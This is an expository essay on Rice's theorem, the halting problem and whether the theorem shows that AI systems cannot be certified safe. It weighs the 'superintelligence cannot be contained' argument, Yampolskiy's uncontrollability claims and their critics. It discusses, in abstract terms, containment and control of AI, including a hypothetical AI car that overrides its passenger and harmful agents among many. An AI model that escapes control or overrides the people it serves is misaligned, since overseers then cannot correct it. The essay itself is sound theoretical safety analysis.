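# Rice's theorem and whether a civilization can certify all its own software safe

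## The question and the terms it needs

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the study of which questions a computer could answer given unlimited time and memory. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his 1951 doctoral dissertation and published it in 1953. He showed that if a property concerns what programs do, rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property. For a long time the theorem mattered mainly to people who build tools for finding bugs. It has since entered the debate about artificial intelligence, where some writers conclude from it that a civilization can never rule out disaster from its own AI systems, and so can never be lastingly secure. Others reply that a civilization does not need to run every possible program and can use only programs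 designed to be checked.

Suppose a civilization has built a powerful program to run a biological laboratory. The laboratory has a vault that holds a lethal pathogen, and the program must never open it. The engineers can study the program's full code for as long as they like and run copies of it on isolated machines. Before they connect it to the real vault, they want to know that it will keep the vault shut for as long as it runs, whatever messages reach it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a simplified version of this situation, in which an AI assistant submits small programs and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether to let it run. The gatekeeper knows the rules exactly, sees all the code and has no deadline. Since no information is missing, any remaining difficulty is computational.

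### Programs, behaviour and specifications

A *program* is a finite text that a computer can carry out, such as a two-line script that adds numbers. An AI system is also a program, and its text is ordinary code plus a very long list of numbers set by training. A program's *behaviour* is everything it does in response to every possible input, however many steps it runs.

Whether the laboratory program has fewer than a thousand lines is a property of its text, and anyone can settle it by counting. Whether the program ever opens the vault is a *semantic property*, a property of its behaviour. If two programs do exactly the same things, a semantic property holds for both or for neither, even if their texts differ. For example, one program might double a number by multiplying it by two, and another by adding the number to itself. A property is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at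 least one lacks it. "Never opens the vault" is non-trivial because a program that stops at once has the property, and a program whose only instruction is to open the vault lacks it.

A *specification* is the precise statement of what a program must or must not do. "On no input, and after no number of steps, does the program issue the command that opens the vault" is a specification. "Do no harm" is not one, because nobody could take a complete record of a run and settle mechanically whether the program had obeyed. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, give the general form. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, after running on input x for s steps, has broken the specification. Then P is safe when

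Safe(P): for every x and every s, not Viol(P, x, s).

The step count s makes each single question finite, since anyone can run P on x for s steps and see what happens. Safety concerns all inputs and all step counts, so no finite list of tests covers every case.

### What an algorithm can settle

A question about programs is *decidable* if a single algorithm stops with the right answer for every program. Whether a program opens the vault within its first million steps on a given input is decidable, because an algorithm can run the program for up to a million steps and check.

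Without the limit of a million steps, the question of whether a program on a given input *ever* opens the vault is only *confirmable*. This means that some algorithm answers yes in every true case and never in a false one, but may run forever when the true answer is no. Here the algorithm is to run the program and wait. Pérez-Acle compares such a procedure to a smoke alarm, because only its ringing is conclusive. The standard example is the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program on a given input ever stops. It is confirmable by running the program until it stops, but Alan Turing's work of 1936 established that it is undecidable.

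A rule is decidable exactly when both compliance and violation are confirmable. If one algorithm could confirm every breach and another could confirm every safe program, the engineers could run the two in alternation, and one would eventually answer. For the vault rule, only breaches are confirmable. Pérez-Acle proves that for some other everyday rules, neither compliance nor violation is confirmable. One is a confidentiality rule, under which a published report must read the same whichever of two secret memos the program received. Another requires that every customer eventually get an answer. In the case of the report, two versions that match so far may differ later, and an observer cannot tell a version that has ended from one that is merely slow.

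Certifying even a very short program as safe can require solving an open mathematical problem. One such program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens the vault if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, is the claim that no such number exists. The program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would prove the conjecture. Pérez-Acle tested the program for between ten and a million steps, and it passed every time because no counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18.

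A *verifier* is a program that checks whether other programs meet a specification, either by judging them directly or by examining evidence about them. It is *sound* if it never approves a program that breaks the specification, and *complete* if it approves every program that meets it. Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Rice's theorem implies that no verifier that always stops can be both sound and complete for a non-trivial semantic property.

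A *certificate* is finite evidence, in a form that a machine can check, that a program meets its specification. As Kang and Kim explain, the usual way to cover an endless run with finite evidence is to find an invariant, which is a fact about the program's state that holds at the start, remains true after every step and rules out a breach. For example, a program might start a counter at 0, add 2 at every step, and open the vault if the counter ever equals 7. The invariant is that the counter is even. It is even at the start, adding 2 keeps it even, and 7 is odd, so the vault never opens. Checking a certificate always finishes, but the search for one may never end.

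An incomplete verifier fails to certify some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle constructs an example. His program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the vault if it finds one. A sound verifier can never accept a certificate for this program, because acceptance would cause the breach. The vault therefore stays closed, and the program is safe even though it has no certificate that the verifier would accept. Such a program exists for every sound verifier and is only slightly longer than the verifier itself. The example is contrived, and when Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs, he found that the obstruction comes from adversarial construction and is not typical of programs in general.

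### Existential security

The last term, existential risk, comes from moral philosophy. Toby Ord defines it as a risk of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he included extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and an inescapable totalitarian regime. Because the loss is permanent, he said, humanity must never suffer such a catastrophe, and it cannot learn to avoid them by trial and error.

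In *The Precipice*, Ord uses *existential security* to mean a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. He considers zero risk an impossible target and warns that pursuing it could backfire. Instead, the total risk over the whole future must be small, which is possible if the risk in each century keeps shrinking. By this definition, a civilization could run the laboratory program with a tiny chance of failure and still be existentially secure.

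### The pessimistic argument

The route from Rice's theorem to permanent insecurity has five steps.

1. Whether a program is safe is a non-trivial property of its behaviour.
2. No algorithm decides such a property for all programs.
3. So a civilization cannot be certain that its software is safe.
4. So some risk always remains.
5. So the risk adds up over time, and lasting security is impossible.

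Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a full defence of the early steps. He treats an alignment property as a set of permitted input-output behaviours and uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no verifier can certify the safe behaviour of a sufficiently general AI over all inputs. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues for the later steps. He holds that we can at best hope for safer AI, never AI that is 100% safe, and that this is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

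Each step can be questioned. Step 1 holds if a specification captures what people mean by safety and harm depends only on the program. The vault example meets both conditions, but "never destabilizes a society" meets neither, because nobody has defined it precisely and the same output might be harmless in one decade and disastrous in the next.

The move from step 1 to step 2 assumes that the programs are written in a *Turing-complete* language, one that can express every computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory. Real machines do have limits, and Kang and Kim grant that undecidability does not strictly apply to a machine with bounded memory. They add that a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2^n states, far more than any defender could check one by one. Rice's theorem concerns the function a program computes, whereas opening a vault is an event during the run. Kang and Kim therefore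 prove undecidability for such events directly, with the same technique.

Most of the dispute concerns the move from "no algorithm for all programs" to "no certainty about ours". *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers study particular programs, never arbitrary ones. It points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure settles every mathematical statement. Step 3 therefore follows only if the programs a civilization needs are among those that nobody can certify. Gumbau Mezquita gives a reason to think they are. He accepts that a proof may exist for one fixed system at one moment, but argues that a truly general AI keeps modifying itself and that no algorithm can tell in advance whether the certified property will survive the next change. The Cambridge paper also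 responds to a related worry, that a superintelligent system might execute arbitrary programs, by saying that its designers could build it not to.

Whether step 4 follows from step 3 depends on the meaning of risk. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program that tests it will never open the vault, so its actual chance of causing a disaster is zero even while nobody can prove this. But if risk means what a civilization has reason to fear, any doubt about a program leaves some risk. Step 4 therefore needs either this second meaning or separate grounds for thinking that some uncertified programs will do harm. The step can also hold without Rice's theorem, because even a finished proof of safety depends on four conditions that Kang and Kim list: the verifier is sound, the underlying mathematical theory is consistent, the definitions express what people mean by safety, and the mathematical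 model matches the deployed system. A civilization that certified every program it ran would still face any risk that one of these conditions fails.

Step 5 requires the remaining risk to persist. If the yearly chance of catastrophe stays constant, however small, the cumulative chance approaches certainty over enough years, but it does not if the yearly chance shrinks fast enough. Step 5 also requires failures from which nobody recovers, which Yampolskiy assumes. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dangers of Superintelligent AI*, he contrasted a hacked account, where the victim gets a new password and moves on, with the most complex software ever made, which would have to be free of bugs on the first try and stay that way for a hundred years or more. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he called the goal a "perpetual safety machine" that must never make a mistake, however advanced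 AI becomes and whoever attacks it. If lasting security means no chance of a mistake, step 5 follows directly from step 4. If it means existential security in Ord's sense, step 5 also requires a premise about how the risk changes from one century to the next, which Rice's theorem does not provide.

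## What Rice's theorem says and how it is proved

The proof of Rice's theorem starts from the halting problem. An algorithm that decided a non-trivial property of what programs compute could also be used to decide whether a given program halts. Since no algorithm can do that, none can decide the property either.

### The halting problem

A program is a finite text, so it can take another program as input, or even its own text, as when a word counter counts the words in its own source code. Suppose an algorithm D always stops and correctly reports, for every program P and every input x, whether P stops on x. A programmer could then use D inside a new program, G. When G receives the text of a program P, it runs D to find out whether P stops when given its own text. G then loops forever if D reports that P stops, and stops if D reports that P runs forever.

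When G runs on its own text, it loops forever if D reports that it stops, and it stops if D reports that it runs forever. D is wrong in both cases, so no correct D exists.

For example, D might run P on x for a million steps and report that P runs forever if it has not stopped by then. When G receives its own text, it must first carry out this whole procedure, which takes more than a million steps. D therefore reports that G runs forever, but G then stops, so D is wrong. Raising the limit to a billion steps fails for the same reason, because G then takes more than a billion steps.

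Halting is confirmable, but running forever is not, because if it were, halting would be decidable. Most of the results below follow from this.

### The theorem and its proof

For each input, a program either returns an output or runs forever. The function that the program computes links inputs to outputs. Mathematicians call this function *partial* because it may have no output for some inputs, and *computable* because a program computes it. Different programs can compute the same function.

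Let C be a set of partial computable functions, for example all those that return 0 for every input. Rice's theorem then reads:

*If C contains some partial computable functions but not all of them, no algorithm decides, for every program P, whether the function that P computes belongs to C.*

To prove it, suppose an algorithm A decides this. Take any program M and any input w. The proof uses A to find out whether M stops on w.

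Let ∅ be the function that has no output for any input. A program that loops forever computes it, so ∅ is a partial computable function and is either in C or not.

Suppose ∅ lies outside C. Since C is not empty, it contains some function f, and some program F computes f. Write a new program T that does the following with any input x:

1. Simulate M on w and ignore the result.
2. Run F on x and return its output.

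If M stops on w, T reaches line 2 on every input x, so it computes f, which belongs to C. If M never stops on w, T never gets past line 1 on any input x, so it computes ∅, which does not belong to C. So A answers yes about T if M stops on w, and no if M runs forever.

If ∅ is in C, we choose f from outside C and write T in the same way. A then outputs no if M stops on w, and yes if M runs forever. So whether or not ∅ is in C, A's output determines whether M stops on w. Since M and w were arbitrary, A would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

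Nobody has to run T. Writing its text takes a moment, and A always stops by assumption. The details of C hardly matter, because the proof needs only one function that differs from ∅ in whether it belongs to C. T computes that function only after finishing a computation that may never end.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, described a program by the set of whole numbers it lists and asked which classes of such sets are confirmable. An algorithm that confirms membership must answer yes after finitely many steps. By then the program has listed only finitely many numbers, and it might go on to list all the others. Rice showed that every non-trivial confirmable class must therefore contain the set of all whole numbers. If a non-trivial class were decidable, both it and its complement would be confirmable, so both would contain that set, which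 is a contradiction.

Both sides of the present dispute could quote Rice's summary of the result. He wrote that there is no general method for obtaining any information about a set from the function that lists it, then added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) proves the theorem in Rocq, a system in which a computer checks every step. The standard proof assumes that ∅, the function that is undefined on every input, either has the property in question or lacks it, but gives no way to tell which. Brossard's proof doesn't need this assumption. It starts from equations in whole numbers, such as x² − y² − z² − 1 = 0. No algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. For each equation, Brossard writes two programs that search for a solution. If they find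 one, the first program goes on to behave like a program that has the property, and the second like a program that lacks it. If there is no solution, both search forever and compute the same function. An algorithm that decided the property would give the two programs different answers exactly when the equation has a solution, so it would solve a problem that no algorithm can solve.

### Why the vault needs its own proof

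The textbook theorem does not literally cover the rule that the laboratory program must never open the vault. Two programs can both add 1 to any number they receive, even if one also opens the vault before returning its answer. They compute the same function, so every set C contains both or neither, and no C expresses the rule.

Some non-trivial questions about what happens during a run are decidable. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, which contrast questions about a machine's workings with questions about what it computes, give the example of whether a given machine ever uses more than 500 cells of its memory tape on a given input. An observer can run the machine until it uses a 501st cell, stops, or returns to an earlier configuration, after which it will repeat itself forever. Each outcome settles the question, and one of them must occur because a machine that stays within 500 cells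 has only finitely many possible configurations.

For the vault, a direct argument shows that no such method exists. Given any program M and input w, we can write a program that simulates M on w and opens the vault if the simulation ends. The simulation must be sealed so that any command in M to open a vault has no effect outside it. The new program then opens the real vault exactly when M stops on w, so an algorithm that decided whether programs ever open the vault would also decide the halting problem. Pérez-Acle uses this construction and credits it to Alfonseca and colleagues, whose 2021 paper on containing a superintelligence prompted the Cambridge reply.

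The idea is older than Rice's theorem. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing answered a question of David Hilbert's by showing that no mechanical procedure can decide which statements of formal logic are provable. As a step in the proof, he showed that no procedure can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. The engineers' problem is the same, with the command that opens the vault in place of the symbol.

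### Which rules evidence can confirm

The vault construction also shows why only breaches of the vault rule can be confirmed in every case. An algorithm that confirmed every compliant program would also confirm every case in which M runs forever, which no algorithm can do. Rice's theorem doesn't show this asymmetry, because it establishes only that a property is undecidable.

Neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed for the rule that a report must not reveal a secret, or for the rule that every customer must get an answer. Pérez-Acle simplifies the secret to a single digit, 0 or 1. The customer rule sets no deadline and no standard for the answers. For each claim in the table below, he writes a program for which the claim is true exactly if M never stops on w.

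| Claim that no algorithm can confirm in every true case | What the program does | If M never stops on w | If M stops on w |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stays shut | Simulates M on w, then opens the vault | The vault stays shut | The vault opens |
| The report hides the secret | Simulates M on w, then publishes the secret | Both reports are empty | The reports differ |
| The report depends on the secret | If the secret is 0, publishes 0; if it is 1, simulates M on w, then publishes 0 | One report reads 0 and the other is empty | Both reports read 0 |
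| Every customer gets an answer | For customer number n, simulates M on w for n steps; answers if M is still running, and otherwise loops forever | Every customer gets an answer | Only finitely many customers get an answer |
| Some customer never gets an answer | For each customer, simulates M on w, then answers | Nobody gets an answer | Everybody gets an answer |

The secrecy results depend on what the observer can see. Pérez-Acle's observer has no clock. An observer who could measure time could detect other leaks, and the rule would be different.

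One criterion explains all five rows. A *finite record* is a list of visible events on finitely many inputs, such as "on input 0, the program opened the vault". Pérez-Acle proves that a class of programs, defined by their visible behaviour, is confirmable if and only if some algorithm can list finite records such that the programs in the class are exactly those whose behaviour includes at least one of the records.

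A class can fail this test because further behaviour can remove a program from it. For example, a program that has not opened the vault may still open it later. The class of leaking programs fails for the same reason. If a program has published a 1 when the secret is 0 and nothing yet when the secret is 1, the two reports differ, but they will match if it later publishes a 1 in the second case too. A class can also fail because no finite amount of behaviour is enough to put a program in it. For example, any record covers only finitely many customers, so it cannot show that every customer will get an answer.

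Any rule about visible behaviour must count a program that runs forever and does nothing visible as either compliant or non-compliant. By the criterion, the class that contains this silent program is confirmable only if it contains every program, because every program does at least what the silent one does. Compliance with a rule that some programs break is therefore confirmable only if the rule demands a visible act, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. The silent program then breaks the rule, and no method can confirm every violation.

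Pérez-Acle's criterion builds on a conjecture in Rice's 1953 paper. Rice imagined a list of finite sets of numbers, which he called key sets. An observer watches every program at once and accepts a program as soon as the numbers it has produced include every number in one of the key sets. Rice conjectured that every confirmable class arises in this way. The result is now called the Rice–Shapiro theorem, after him and Norman Shapiro. In its modern form, a confirmable property holds for a computable function if and only if it holds for some finite part of that function, meaning its outputs on finitely many inputs. The criterion extends this from outputs to actions such as opening a vault.

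The criterion rules out a single method that eventually confirms *every* program that keeps the vault shut, but some individual programs can still be certified. The program that counts upward in twos and opens the vault if it reaches 7 has a short certificate based on its text, although no record of its run could show that the vault will stay shut forever. Pérez-Acle's summary, that checkable evidence can establish only what a finite record settles, is therefore too strong as a statement about individual programs.

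### What the theorem assumes

Rice's theorem does not make the safety of any single program undecidable, even that of the program that opens the vault if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Of two algorithms, one that always prints "safe" and one that always prints "unsafe", one must be right about this program. Its safety is therefore decidable in the technical sense, even though nobody knows which algorithm is right. A question can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many cases.

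The engineers lack a proof, and running the program longer does not supply one. Pérez-Acle's tests could find breaches. As a control, he ran a program that opens the vault if it finds a square number of at least one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001. But a test does not show what a program would do after the test's limit.

Partial progress on Goldbach's conjecture does not certify the program either. *Fourth moments of prime exponential sums and exceptional sets* (2026) cites one of the best-known partial results, which Chen proved in 1973: every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. The program opens the vault unless *both* numbers are prime, so Chen's theorem does not prove that the vault stays shut. Small differences in wording matter as much. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial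 Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a version of Goldbach's conjecture with one altered formula, which let the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for every even number from 6 upward. The proof checker Lean accepted a proof of this altered version.

A program can also become certified without any change to its text. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is equivalent to a statement that a computer can test one number at a time. A program that opens the vault at the first counterexample was therefore in the same position as the Goldbach program. Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge used an AI model to produce a Lean proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. The program is now provably safe. The proof is enormous,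 and mathematicians had only begun to work out its strategy when Tao wrote, but a machine can check a proof that no one yet understands.

If the conjecture is false, running the Goldbach program will eventually expose the breach. If the conjecture is true and can be proved from the accepted axioms, a computer that checks all possible proofs in order will eventually find a proof. If it is true but cannot be proved from those axioms, both the program and the proof search will run forever. For any sound and computable method of proof, there are safe programs that it cannot prove safe, but nobody knows whether the Goldbach program is one of them.

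The theorem needs infinitely many cases, so it doesn't apply when the length of programs is limited. For any length k, a finite table gives the correct verdict for every program of at most k characters. But no algorithm can produce the right table for every k, because we could then judge any program by looking it up in the table for its length, which the theorem rules out.

Rice showed that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial class even when it only has to be right about programs that return an output for every input, and may give wrong answers, or none, about all others. He showed that the same holds for the narrower class of primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that, on input n, simulates M on w for n steps and returns 1 if M has stopped by then, and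 0 otherwise. This program always finishes, but it returns 1 for some n exactly when M stops on w. A guarantee that every request will finish is therefore not enough to make a rule about all requests decidable.

The theorem also assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. If programs have a fixed time limit, every rule in the table becomes decidable, though an algorithm that is always right must run for roughly the whole limit on some programs. The theorem rules out only algorithms that always stop and are always right. It does not rule out a gatekeeper that may reject safe programs, such as one that accepts only programs on a checkable approved list.

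### Why intelligence, speed and chance do not help

A sufficiently advanced AI could certify more programs than human engineers can. For example, if it proved the Riemann hypothesis, it could certify a program that does harm only after finding a counterexample to the hypothesis. But to decide whether every program is safe, it would have to do something that no algorithm can do.

The *Church–Turing thesis* links algorithms in general to the machines in Turing's proof. It holds that a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Turing described in 1936, can work out anything that a definite step-by-step method can. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Turing argued that his machines could do anything a person could do in carrying out such a method. The thesis is not a theorem, because "definite method" is an informal idea. The evidence for it is that very different formal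 definitions, including one that Alonzo Church published shortly before Turing's, turned out to describe the same functions.

Faster hardware makes no difference, because the proofs assume no limit on running time. A slow computer with enough time and memory can decide anything a fast one can. Quantum computers don't help either, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though often very slowly. Greater intelligence also makes no difference, as long as the intelligent system is itself a program. If an AI always stopped and gave a correct verdict on every program, it would be the algorithm D or A in the proofs above, and the same constructions would produce a program that it misjudges.

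Adding missed programs to a verifier one at a time does not make it approve every safe program either. If the engineers approve the safe program that searches for a certificate of its own safety, the new verifier misses another program of the same kind. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound verifier for the vault rule misses infinitely many safe programs, so no finite number of additions is enough.

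A physical device that went beyond Turing machines would escape the argument, but even one that correctly answered every halting question about ordinary programs could not settle all of Pérez-Acle's rules. It could settle the vault rule, because the engineers could ask it whether a search for a breach ever stops. It could not always settle whether each customer eventually gets an answer, because this involves a separate halting question for each of infinitely many customers. Pérez-Acle shows that this rule and the secrecy rule require a stronger device, one that answers halting questions about machines that can consult the first device.

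Randomness does not help either. Suppose a verifier flips coins as it works and, for every program, gives the right verdict with probability at least 2/3. An ordinary algorithm could then find the right verdict without flipping coins. For s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it runs the verifier for s steps on every possible sequence of s coin flips and records the share of sequences that lead to each verdict. It stops when one verdict's share exceeds one half. That verdict must be correct, because the wrong verdict's share never exceeds 1/3. The algorithm always stops, because the correct verdict's share climbs towards a value of at least 2/3. The number of sequences doubles with each added flip, so the algorithm is impractically slow, but it would still decide an undecidable question, so no such verifier exists.

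The probability of 2/3 must hold for each program separately, so a verifier that is right about 99% of the programs engineers submit does not contradict these results.

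## From Rice's theorem to the claim that AI cannot be certified safe

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that works for all programs, but a civilization needs to certify only the programs it runs. Several writers argue that advanced AI removes this distinction, because a sufficiently general system could end up running any program.

### The containment argument

The best-known version is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, which concerns a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the best human minds. They assume that somebody has written perfectly reliable safety rules in a precise programming language, and ask whether anyone could enforce them. Enforcement involves two tasks. The *harming problem* is to decide, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D would harm humans. The *control problem* is to stop R from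 running on D if that would harm humans, and to let it run otherwise.

The vault proof becomes a proof that the harming problem is undecidable if we replace the command that opens the vault with HarmHumans, a routine that harms people. A perfect controller would have to solve the harming problem, so no algorithm can be a perfect controller.

This result is about all programs, but a superintelligence is only one program. The paper therefore assumes that the machine and the world are arbitrarily complex, so the machine must be able to simulate every Turing machine, and its input, the state of the world, must include every input that a Turing machine could receive. The machine must also be able to carry out HarmHumans. Under these assumptions, studying a single machine does not avoid the difficulty, because it can receive infinitely many programs as input. No algorithm could decide, for every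 input, whether this one machine would do harm.

Whether the machine is safe on *all* inputs is an easier question. If it runs any program it receives, and such a program can call HarmHumans, the machine is unsafe, because one possible input is a program that calls HarmHumans immediately. Engineers can see this and refuse to connect it. If they connected it anyway, no gatekeeper could let through all the harmless inputs and block all the harmful ones.

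Alfonseca and colleagues also claim less than their title suggests. They note that many individual programs are predictable despite the halting problem, and that approximate methods might judge harm with an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. People already run billions of programs on connected computers without formal guarantees, and are confident for practical purposes that none will start a nuclear war. The researchers question whether this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. They also reject the usual remedy of restricting programs and inputs to a verifiable class, as engineers do for train scheduling, because they think a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a Turing-complete language and the state of the world as its input.

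### Wider claims of uncontrollability

Yampolskiy moves from certification to control in general. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control such a system could also control simpler ones. He accepts that engineers can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) includes an argument from paradox. If an AI must obey every order literally and somebody orders it to disobey, it fails to follow the order whatever it does. At the other extreme is an AI that decides for itself what is good for people. The paper's example is a self-driving car that stops at the gym because it judges that its passenger needs a workout. The passenger may be safe but is no longer in control. Yampolskiy holds that every arrangement between these extremes trades some safety for some control, so that humanity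 is "either protected or respected, but not both".

The paradox shows that no system can obey every order a person could phrase. The vault rule does not require obedience to anyone, so the paradox does not apply to it. The car example raises the question of who should decide, but the answer does not depend on what algorithms can compute.

Another of Yampolskiy's arguments is closer to Rice's theorem. If solving one problem requires solving a second that is known to be unsolvable, the first is unsolvable too. He collects impossibility results from many fields that he thinks AI control would have to overcome. The principle is sound, but it applies only if control requires solving the second problem in its general form. Verifying the tic-tac-toe program does not require solving the halting problem for all programs. The same might be true of verifying a far more capable system, and a list of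 general impossibility results cannot show whether it is.

Yampolskiy's argument also depends heavily on his standard of success. He wrote in 2020 that with existential risk there is "no such thing as partial safety". By this standard any remaining doubt is a failure, and Rice's theorem is only one of many sources of doubt. The theorem also does not support his view, reported in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that an AI catastrophe is close to certain. An undecidable question can have the answer "safe" in nearly every case that people encounter.

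Part of Yampolskiy's case rests on missing evidence. According to SciTechDaily, he reviewed the literature and found no proof that AI can be controlled. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* treats his 2022 paper as having established that the control problem has no solution. But the absence of a proof that something is possible does not prove that it is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes a warning on this point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The claim that safe AI is impossible covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

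Other writers start from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent formal theory cannot prove some true statements if it contains enough arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) applies the theorem to the guardrails that block undesirable prompts. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues combine it with the halting problem and conclude that perfect alignment, or full agreement between an AI's behaviour and human values, is mathematically unattainable. Their earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), argues that a general AI must be able to express every computation, so it will meet true statements that its formal framework cannot prove. It will then have to act on rules of thumb or outside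 data, with unpredictable results. On this argument, any system that supervises the AI will also be incomplete, as will any supervisor of that system.

The weak step is inferring that unpredictable software is uncontrollable. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and print one if it finds it. Nobody knows whether the program will ever print anything, but we can be sure it will never open a vault, because it contains no command to do so. Engineers need to predict only the behaviour that their specification mentions.

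Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard misalignment as inevitable, so they propose running many AI agents with different goals that keep one another in check. They argue that the probability of all the agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, if their goals are independent. But a single harmful agent can be enough to do damage. If each of ten independent agents has a 1% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is 1 in 10^20, while the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. The proposal therefore depends on whether the other agents could stop the harmful one in time. The experiment did not test this. The researchers had language models debate ten ethical topics in 1,029 comments, with a person or some of the models acting as provocateurs, and measured how far opinions spread and shifted.

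### Whether the theorem applies to machines

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. Rice's theorem concerns only the function a machine computes, and Fox argues that the traits people want from AI depend on more than that. A chatbot that took a year over each reply would hardly count as intelligent, however good its replies. An algorithm that finds the right manoeuvre too late to stop a bus full of children from going over a cliff has not acted morally. Containment can also depend on how a machine computes its output. A machine might write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then return the same output as a harmless machine, but anyone able to watch its memory would learn the secret.

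Fox concludes that Rice's theorem cannot show that these traits are undecidable, and that Alfonseca and colleagues were wrong to infer from it that no algorithm can recognise intelligence. He grants that they are right about containment if containment concerns only outputs.

He is right about the scope of Rice's theorem, but the proofs about the harming problem and the vault don't use it, so they still rule out the verifier. Requiring programs to be fast doesn't help either. Suppose we change Pérez-Acle's example of a program that always finishes so that it simulates one step of the machine for each character of its input and opens the vault if the machine has stopped by then. This program responds quickly to every input, but it is safe only if the machine never stops. So no algorithm can decide which programs are both fast and safe, as long as "fast" allows more time for longer inputs.

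Fox leaves open whether the traits he discusses are decidable. He tries to show that a trait can be undecidable even if it depends on more than the function a machine computes. His example is the set of machines that have exactly n states and stop on every input. He supposes that for each n some algorithm recognises these machines, and infers that a single algorithm works for every n. That does not follow, because if the machines all use the same symbols, only finitely many have n states, and a separate table for each n could list the ones that stop on every input. His conclusion is still true, since the vault rule is such a trait.

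### One verifier for all programs or a certificate for each

The same confusion can carry an argument from Rice's theorem to the claim that AI cannot be certified. The two statements differ in the order of "some" and "every":

- Rice's theorem: there is no verifier V such that, for *every* program P, V judges P correctly.
- The pessimistic claim: there is *some* program P that we need such that every sound verifier V fails to certify P.

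Rice's theorem does not imply that AI cannot be certified safe. No algorithm can predict the behaviour of every program, but this does not show that any particular program is impossible to certify. CSER, the Cambridge centre, relies on this distinction when it replies that engineers study particular programs. Its simplest example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, whose behaviour anyone can predict completely. CSER also points to engineers who have proved that an operating system correctly implements its design.

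A harder example is a puzzle that Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how difficult containment would be. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and writes the most symbols that any machine with its number of states can write before stopping. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. When their paper appeared, mathematicians had not settled the five-state case, and about 40 machines were believed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled that case with a computer-checked proof, though the general problem remains undecidable.

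The pessimistic claim, read literally, is false for every safe program. If P is safe, a verifier that approves P and rejects everything else is sound, and it certifies P. The safety of any finite set of programs is also decidable in the same technical sense as the safety of the Goldbach program, because some algorithm prints the correct list of verdicts. A civilization runs only finitely many programs at any moment, so the safety of its current software is always decidable in this sense.

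The engineers cannot use this because they do not know which list is correct. They need a reason to believe a particular answer, so the dispute is about whether the programs a civilization wants have certificates that people can find and have grounds to trust.

### Safe programs that a theory cannot certify

The strongest answer to CSER is that some individual programs are safe but have no proof of safety in a given theory. Suppose that the engineers write their proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for nearly all of ordinary mathematics. Consider a program that lists the consequences of these axioms and opens the vault if it ever finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the vault stays shut forever. But proving this in ZFC would amount to proving in ZFC that ZFC is consistent, and Gödel also showed that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.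 ZFC can prove that the program does no harm within any particular number of steps, but it cannot prove that the program never does harm.

Such a program can be fairly small. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) wrote out a machine with 7,910 states that ZFC can prove neither to stop nor to run forever, assuming a stronger set theory is consistent. According to *The Busy Beaver Competition*, a survey first published in 2009, their machine looks for a counterexample to a statement about graphs that Harvey Friedman had linked to the consistency of set theory. Listing the theorems of ZFC directly would have taken many more states. The survey also lists later versions with 5,349 and then 1,919 states.

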